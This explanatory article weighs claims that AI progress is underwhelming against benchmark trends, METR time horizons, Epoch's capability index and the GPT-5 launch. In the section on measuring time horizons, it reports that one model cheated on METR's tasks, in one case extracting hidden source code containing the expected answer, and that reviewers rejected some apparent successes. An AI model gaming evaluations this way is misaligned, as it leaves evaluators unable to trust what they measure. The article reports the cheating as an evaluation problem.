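# Is AI Progress Underwhelming? Expectations, Measured Progress and Shortening Timelines

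## What the complaint claims and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as holding a conversation or writing a program. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most public attention has gone to large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and then train further to solve problems and use software. OpenAI and its main rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, release stronger models every few months, and their leaders have publicly predicted that AI will soon do much of the work that people do now. Critics and supporters disagree about whether the technology has kept up with such predictions, and about what the answer implies for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial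 revolution did.

In January 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport made a typical version of the complaint in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had predicted that the first AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) might "join the workforce" in 2025. Newport concluded that agents "failed to live up to their hype" and had become good at programming but little else. In one of his examples, an OpenAI agent spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. MIT Technology Review (2025) had already called 2025 "a year of reckoning", and in August 2026 a column in India's Business Standard, *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, argued that AI "is over-promising and has under-arrived".

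Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, takes the opposite view. Todd founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice with a focus on AI risk. In his account, nearly everyone who made forecasts over the previous 18 months expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only modestly, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd has a personal interest in this conclusion because in March 2025 he published an article arguing for a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at nearly all non-physical work, by 2030, and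 many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. He does say that his own forecasts were also too slow.

Newport and Todd disagree less than their titles suggest, and they could both be right. Newport compares AI with a sentence about the output of companies, while Todd compares it mostly with numerical forecasts of test scores. Todd also agrees that large effects on employment and national income have not appeared.

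### Capability, impact and benchmarks

The terms "capability" and "impact" distinguish these comparisons. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, and impact is AI's measurable effect on work, output, employment or science. The political writer Richard Hanania makes the same distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He writes that people who predicted that AI would improve very fast "have clearly been correct", and he finds the absence of disruption all the more puzzling because of this.

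Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, for example, consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. After that, the score barely moves, however much the systems improve. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to mark. *AI is Racing Forward*, a late-2024 essay from Second Thoughts, contrasts passing the bar exam with practising law, and adds that tasks with clear right answers are also the easiest to train an AI on. High scores may therefore overstate what the systems can do.

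### Four meanings of "underwhelming"

Someone who calls AI progress underwhelming may mean that it has been slower than company leaders promised. Testing this promise claim requires a statement by a named person that gives a deadline and an outcome others can check. Altman's sentence is hard to test because he wrote that agents "may" join the workforce and "materially change" what companies produce, and gave no figure for either. A fair test would collect many statements, rather than treat the boldest executive's boldest remark as the industry's promise, and count how many came true on time. If they tended to come true up to a year late, the promise claim would hold, but in a mild form.

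The forecast claim is that progress has been slower than independent forecasters expected. The evidence is predictions recorded before the outcome by people with no product to sell. The claim holds if results fall below the middle forecast on most questions, and fails if they land above it. The result depends heavily on which questions one picks. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, reports a middle forecast of 40% on FrontierMath against a result of 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the same respondents guessed 20 percentage points too low. Neither result supports the complaint, and only the Cybench result supports Todd.

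The slowdown claim is that AI is improving more slowly than it did before, regardless of what anyone expected. Testing it requires a measure that stays comparable over several years. A single disappointing product or flat scores on a saturated benchmark cannot establish a slowdown.

The usefulness claim is that AI is less useful than its test scores suggest. Many sceptics held this view by late 2026. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) grants that programmers find the new tools valuable, but calls this "interesting, but bounded". He uses the word vaporware (software that a firm announces and never delivers) only for the promised AI future. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* concedes that models are impressively good at writing, coding and mathematics, but still predicts "a great disappointment", arguing that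 they lack consistent reasoning and long-term planning.

Testing the usefulness claim requires measuring similar systems both on benchmarks and in real work. The technology writer Ramez Naam published such a comparison in November 2026, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI succeeds with a stated probability. In data from inside the companies, Naam finds 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. (The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.) Business Standard's column cites a survey in which only 6% of workers used agents daily, but low usage is weaker evidence because people can leave a capable tool unused for years,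 out of habit or because their employer has not reorganised the work around it.

The year 2025 shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. If Newport is right that agents fell short of what Altman promised, the promise claim was true. That same year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts and superforecasters about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, several years earlier than forecast, so the forecast claim was false on that benchmark.

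A reader who expected faster progress could have been disappointed by the same months. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a very rapid climb to superhuman AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that actual progress was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, later raised the estimate to 75%.

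### Why steady exponential growth looks slow at first

Todd describes a mistake he made that bears on all four claims. He had instinctively treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%, and had not appreciated that it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

When something grows exponentially, it multiplies by the same factor in every period. A percentage cannot keep doubling, because it stops at 100, so it helps to work with the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04, and going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25, which is nearly the same step. Going from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.23. Now suppose that a series of models starts at 2% and that the odds double every six months, with no change of pace at any point:

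| Years elapsed | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 72% | 84% | 91% |

The score reaches 91% after four and a half years, but someone who drew a straight line through the first year would expect that to take about sixteen. In the third year the score rises from 25% to 57%, and someone who starts watching then may conclude that something has suddenly changed. In the last six months it gains only seven points, and a newcomer might report a plateau.

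The arithmetic shows that a low early score is compatible with rapid growth, but not whether that growth will continue. Early gains are also hard to distinguish from noise, because on a benchmark of 300 problems, the difference between 2% and 4% is six problems.

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so no single one can settle the slowdown claim. To track progress over a longer period, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks on a single scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The method assigns each AI system a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where capability equals difficulty. On such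 a curve, every equal step in C multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, as in the table above. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a value of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, a value of 150. Epoch AI explains that, in theory, a ten-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects that this equality comes from the modelling assumptions. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

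### Timelines, medians and most likely dates

In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as a probability for each possible date. The milestone needs stating because different people have different ones in mind, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*. For example, AI that can do every task on a computer is a more demanding milestone than AI that can take over AI research.

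The most likely date and the median date in a forecast are easy to confuse. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028, 14% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years and "never". Her most likely date, or mode, is 2028. Her median, the date by which she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2030, because that is when the running total passes 50%. If 2028 ends without the milestone, her forecast has not failed, because she gave that outcome a 72% chance.

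AI 2027 depicted something close to the course of events its authors thought most likely. However, their actual forecasts put AI that outperforms human programmers about a year and a half later than the story did, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. Progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore less disappointing for them than for a reader who took the title as a forecast.

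### The two inferences

A post from April 2025, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, connects the complaint to a date: its title gives the conclusion, and among its grounds is that progress "does not seem like a fast exponential trend". Written out in full, the argument from underwhelming progress to distant transformative AI needs something like these premises:

1. AI has fallen short of what people said it would do by now. (The promise claim, or the forecast claim if "people" means independent forecasters.)
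2. The cause is weak growth in what AI can do, as opposed to inflated promises or slow adoption. (The slowdown claim, or the usefulness claim if test scores have risen and ability at real work has not.)
3. Growth will stay weak. (The slowdown claim, plus the assumption that no new method, and no help from AI in AI research, will reverse it.)
4. At that pace, the distance still to cover will take decades. (None of the four claims establishes this, though the usefulness claim bears on it.)

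The first premise is the easiest to support but adds the least to the argument. A broken promise should lengthen the timelines of people who took their dates from company leaders, and hardly anyone else's. A missed independent forecast would matter more, because many people's timelines rely on such forecasts. The premise about distance can support the conclusion even without any complaint about pace. Second Thoughts' essay called the speed of progress astonishing and still judged AGI to be far away, comparing AI to "a speedboat crossing the Pacific Ocean".

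The opposing inference gained ground in the autumn of 2026, when, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports, some people who had placed the most extreme dangers about a decade away moved them to the next few years. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who lists several measures of rapid growth and concludes: "Extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines." That sentence leaves out some steps:

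1. Measured capability has been growing fast. (The slowdown claim must be false, or at least any slowing must be slight.)
2. It will keep growing at that rate or faster. (This goes beyond all four claims. Spending and computing power must keep rising, or AI must speed up its own development.)
3. Measured capability carries over to the milestone, so that a system with high enough scores can do the work that the milestone describes. (The usefulness claim must be false, or the gap must close in time.)
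4. The necessary level is only a few years of growth away.

Todd's main finding, that forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, is not in the list. It gives people who relied on those forecasts a reason to expect the milestone sooner, but it does not establish how far away the milestone is.

Sceptics mostly attack the assumption that measured capability carries over beyond the tests. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the best-known time-horizon graph covers only software tasks and counts 50% success as enough. *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, a September 2026 column in News India Times, observes that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where feedback is fast and answers are clearly right or wrong. Curing cancer, by contrast, requires experiments on living systems that take years to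 respond.

If AI does worse in real work than in tests, how long that delays the milestone depends on whether the gap is growing. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth makes up for even large shortfalls. A 33-fold shortfall is about five doublings, so if the time horizon doubled every four months in both real work and tests, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months, a short delay in a debate about decades. But Naam also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trends imply. If that continued, the delay would lengthen every year. His figures matter especially because they come from AI companies' own research, which AI would have to take over before it could speed up its own development.

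## Two measures of the trend: METR's time horizons and Epoch's index

Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's time horizon, which both cover several years of models, dominate the debate over the slowdown claim. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published its first time-horizon graph in March 2025. Writers on AI safety take the graph very seriously. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) mentions one who likened it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that shaped the world's response to climate change.

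Both measures have risen faster since 2024 than before. That finding is fairly secure, but the values for particular models are much less certain, and the time horizon covers a narrow kind of work.

### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. Most of the rest take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

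The researchers then hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (A geometric mean averages the logarithms, so one very slow person distorts it less than it would an ordinary average.) For 21 tasks they had no human times and used their own estimates.

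Next they gave the same tasks to each AI model, about eight times per task, together with software that let it run commands. A computer marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's index uses the same S-shaped curve, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans rather than on AI systems' scores.

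The formula gives the odds of success as (h/t)^β. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at four-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of 16 when the tasks are 16 times longer, so β is 1. The odds are 1 to 1 at the midpoint between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, which is √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. This model therefore has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the curve predicts 33% success on two-hour tasks and 11% on eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

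An AI with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do, so the horizon is not the time the AI spends working. Its success rate also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

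### From seven months to four

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while its o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. When Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date, the models fell close to a straight line, with a doubling time of about seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate. The researchers noticed that o3 lay above the line and that growth might have sped up in 2024, but they put little confidence in the speed-up because they had only seven leading models from that period.

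Later models supported the faster trend. In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days under the old version to 131 under the new one, and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89. Most of the models were the same in both versions, and the change came mainly from the tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Because the estimates depend this much on the choice of tasks, the difference between 89 days and 131 means little, and four months is a reasonable round figure for the recent doubling time.

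For forecast dates, the difference between seven months and four is large. Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone, partly because a new employee needs about that long to start being useful. Getting from one hour to 167 hours takes log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings:

| Doubling time | Basis | Time from a one-hour horizon to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to 2025 | 4.3 years |
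| 131 days | METR, version 1.1, models since 2023 | 2.6 years |
| 4 months | Round figure for the recent pace | 2.5 years |
| 89 days | METR, version 1.1, models since 2024 | 1.8 years |

In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* described METR's study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That reading was reasonable then, but it is much harder to defend with a doubling time of four months.

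Some people who accepted the faster pace expected it to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, put growth at ten times a year and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, and could not keep expanding it so quickly once it took up a large share of their computing power. By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's October estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a doubling time of 3.6 months from the November update, which corresponds to growth of ten times a year.

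### The top of the scale

To measure a model, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks the best models could not do, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called version 1.1 "nearly saturated". The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the uncertainty interval ran from five to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

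In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, to its time horizon results. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and its 80% horizon was about three hours. At the same time, METR noted on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts such attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The problem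 affects other models too. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

METR responded with a harder set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal reports that, measured on these, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. A one-month horizon, or 167 hours, is only about two doublings away, which would take seven months at the latest pace. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching it had been mid-2029.

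The slowdown claim depends on the slope of METR's trend, which is more trustworthy than the individual points. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, all the models look better together and the doubling time barely changes. Another weakness is that METR treats each human time as exactly known, even when only a few people attempted the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for the people who failed raised them by 28 to 47%.

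ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too. Another concern is that, in version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. These tasks determine the newest models' scores.

### How much the tasks resemble work

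The larger dispute is about what a horizon of a week means. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it means almost nothing, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a tiny, biased sample of METR's peers. METR largely concedes that the tasks are contrived. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with other people or AI systems, and few penalize mistakes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that automatically scored tasks are the kind on which reinforcement learning works best, but it finds the trend clear enough that METR is probably measuring something real.

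Some of these objections imply that the horizon is too long by a constant factor, which means a fixed delay because the horizon grows exponentially. Marcus and others object to the 50% standard. An 80% horizon that is four to six times shorter lags by two to 2.6 doublings, or eight to ten months at the recent pace. METR's human testers were also new to the code they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A model that matches a contractor at a given task length would need another nine to 17 months of growth to match a maintainer.

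The evidence is mixed on whether the factor for reliability is constant. The 50% and 80% trends have had similar slopes overall, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%, a much wider gap than in the original paper. METR later corrected the 14 hours to 12. Nobody knows whether the factor is constant at higher levels of reliability. Marcus wants results at 95% or 99% because he considers unreliability the main problem with these systems. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could ruin the result. It expects the trend to be similar, but this is a guess.

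Tasks with no clear right answer are harder to assess. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them just as fast, which supports the idea of a constant factor. However, a computer could mark even these messy tasks. METR's November tests went further by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The zero result is evidence of a gap but not of a growing one, because it doesn't show how fast models are improving at such work. The best evidence that the gap is growing is still Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI.

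Reading the graph's logarithmic scale as a measure of difficulty also assumes that the step from three minutes to 30 is as hard as the step from 30 minutes to five hours, which may not be true. Todd mentions that many people expect growth to become faster than exponential, because an AI with general skills in planning and correcting its own errors could use them on a project of any length. A reader of his post replied that human skills do not extend this way, since a junior programmer who becomes good at tasks of several weeks is still far from able to guide a project with a million lines of code.

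### The cost objection

A longer horizon would be less impressive if companies achieved it just by spending more on each task. Current models can do a great deal of computation while they work on a task (called inference, as opposed to training), and a graph of success rates doesn't show what this costs. If the cost per task rose faster than the length of the task, an AI with a horizon of one month might be more expensive than the person it was supposed to replace, in which case the trend would be real but of little economic use.

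Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that AI's cost stays near 3% of the human cost. Todd gives a more favourable example, a one-hour coding task that costs 30 cents with AI and $30 with a person. If the ratio is anywhere near this, AI would still be cheaper even if inference costs rose tenfold relative to wages, so the objection is weak for tasks that AI can complete.

It has more force for tasks with no fixed end point. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors do about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised record, and calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement.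 Above that budget, the money is better spent on people. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress at any budget, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

These results are compatible with Redwood's. An AI can be extremely cheap for the tasks it can do, yet poor value once it has run out of good ideas. Low prices per task do not keep total spending down, because people respond by giving the AI more to do. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, reports that the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

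### Epoch's index and the jump at Mythos

Epoch AI's index combines dozens of benchmarks, so quirks of METR's tasks cannot explain its results. Epoch AI also finds a faster trend that began in early 2024. Todd notes that people were saying just then that training on ever more text had hit a wall. The ixbt.com article puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

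Naam reports a rule of thumb for comparing the two measures, in which about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule, fourteen points a year means 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is almost exactly METR's figure. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured. A high score on the index also does not mean that a model can do a job well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

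In the spring of 2026, progress seemed for a while to have accelerated again. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6, and on Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, the new model represented about six months of progress. Estimates of the acceleration are not very reliable, because they depend heavily on where the new trend line starts. Anthropic estimates that the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 if the change began with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6.

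The jump nearly disappears when Anthropic's figures are converted to Epoch AI's scale. Outsiders who did this found Mythos roughly on trend, and Marcus used their result to argue that the alarm was misplaced. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that the conversion uses the same data, so it is not a second measurement of the model. It compares Mythos with models from the whole industry instead of only Anthropic's. Anthropic had been behind its competitors on the index, so Mythos could be a large advance for the company and still be close to the industry trend.

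Before METR published its result, Todd said that Mythos's 80% horizon should be around six hours if the model was as far ahead as Anthropic's index suggested. METR's estimate was about three hours, although Naam reads it as four. Mythos therefore fell short of the prediction by up to one doubling, but it had still gained at least one and a half doublings in two months over Opus 4.6, whose horizon was one hour. METR's intervals are wide, so this hardly settles whether Mythos was as far ahead as the index suggested.

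Todd thought the most plausible explanations for the jump were a fluke, possibly with some catching up, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times the size. A company that increases its computing power this much at once gets some of its future progress early, and it cannot repeat the step every two months. Todd doubted the more dramatic explanation, that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He put more weight on outside estimates that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive than on the fourfold gain reported in Anthropic's survey. Since research also needs computing power, a 1.6-fold gain would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times, but the jump required a threefold speedup. Anthropic also credited the advance to human research.

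What came next fitted the idea of a single step. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released within days of announcing Mythos, was back on the old line. That is not strong evidence by itself, because Opus is a smaller class of model and this one appeared too soon to have benefited much from Mythos's help. But later public models did not clearly break the pattern. Even Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, who believes that an acceleration is under way, grants that someone looking only at public models could make a case for one step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

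The case for acceleration now relies on models that Anthropic has not released. METR examined these models in the autumn and concluded that progress on Anthropic's index had been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that this "was not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". If METR is right, a larger training run may still explain the jump at Mythos, but not the faster progress over the whole year.

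## The launch of GPT-5 and the change of mood that followed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about a year after the start of the faster growth that METR and Epoch AI measured. Many people nevertheless took the model as proof that AI progress had stalled. The mood reversed four months later, largely because of a model that scored no higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

### What OpenAI promised and what it released

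Altman had led people to expect something extraordinary. He had called GPT-4 "the dumbest model any of you will ever have to use again", according to Windows Central. TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5* reported that he compared the model's development to the Manhattan Project in a podcast shortly before the launch. He also said he had felt useless when the model answered an emailed question that he couldn't, as NDTV reported in *"I Feel Useless"*. At the launch he likened GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to a college student, and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models".

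Altman had publicly described GPT-5 in duller terms in February, as a system that would combine OpenAI's existing lines of models, including o3, according to *GPT 5*, a timeline on the website LifeArchitect that quotes his plan. OpenAI released something close to this. GPT-5 had a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model that worked through harder problems step by step before answering, and a router to decide where to send each request. The fast model replaced GPT-4o and the reasoning model replaced o3, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*.

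When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes how the router failed almost immediately and the company gave paying users their old models back. Many people missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and more than 4,000 signed a petition for its return. On the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Altman himself admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025).

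Reviews of the model itself were more favorable. The technology newsletter Platformer found it clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing, and often faster. But much of the press treated the launch as news about AI in general. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* asked whether AI had plateaued. Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s All Things Considered* quotes Newport as saying on the radio program that GPT-5 "was not a transformative piece of technology".

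### The case for a stall

In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of his article for The New Yorker, Newport gave a technical reason to expect a plateau. GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their large gains to pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Companies had made the models bigger and trained them on more text, but some time after GPT-4 this began to bring smaller gains. From autumn 2024 they therefore turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. If he is right, benchmark scores can keep rising even though the general leaps have ended. He quotes Marcus, who had heard few companies describe the models of 2025 as much more useful than those of 2024.

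Marcus's *GPT-5* was harsher about the product but made a more fundamental argument. He has maintained since the 1990s that neural networks fail when a problem differs too much from their training examples, which researchers call distribution shift. An Arizona State University study that appeared in the week of the launch described models' step-by-step reasoning as "a brittle mirage" outside the training data. GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess. Marcus wrote that the same failures kept recurring after half a trillion dollars of investment and dozens of attempts by several companies, so scaling alone would not lead to AGI. He allowed that GPT-5 might be a moderate improvement. His conclusion does not depend on a slowdown in benchmark scores, because he thinks benchmarks do not capture the underlying problem.

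One answer to both critics was that GPT-5 did not test scaling, because OpenAI had not tried a much larger model. The forum post *Notes and updates on GPT-5* made this point, and a reader replied that it did not explain why OpenAI had not built one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to a shortage of computing power: companies did not have enough chips for a huge pre-training run as well as experiments and daily use. That explanation supports part of Newport's case, because it implies that pre-training had become the less attractive way to spend money, at least for a time.

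### GPT-5's place on the trends

tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, collected METR's results when they came out. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, against one hour and 50 minutes for the previous record holder, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, and one hour and 32 minutes for o3. At 80% reliability the record rose from 20 minutes to 25.

GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, and the trend line for reasoning models passes through 150.1 on the day of its launch. The score is 150 by definition, but the line depends on all the record-setting models. Epoch AI fitted the line in September 2026 and included a year of later models, so nobody could have consulted it at the time of the launch. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford also found the model's advance in line with the trend on one benchmark, FrontierMath.

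How large the advance looks depends on the starting point. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and that GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. Setting the gain over GPT-4 beside the gain over o3 gives this:

| GPT-5 compared with | Time between releases | Gain on Epoch AI's index | Growth in time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29 months | 23.8 points | 25 times | 6.2 months |
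| o3 | 3.7 months | 2.9 points | 1.5 times | 6.5 months |

The step from o3 was small because it covered less than four months. The pace was nearly the same in both rows, although the second is fragile: Kwa and colleagues give o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, which would reduce the growth to 1.25 times. Both doubling times are also closer to METR's original seven months than to the faster recent trend. GPT-5 was therefore poor evidence of a slowdown, but it was equally poor evidence of the leap that OpenAI had advertised. (METR's revision in January 2026 made the gain over GPT-4 larger.)

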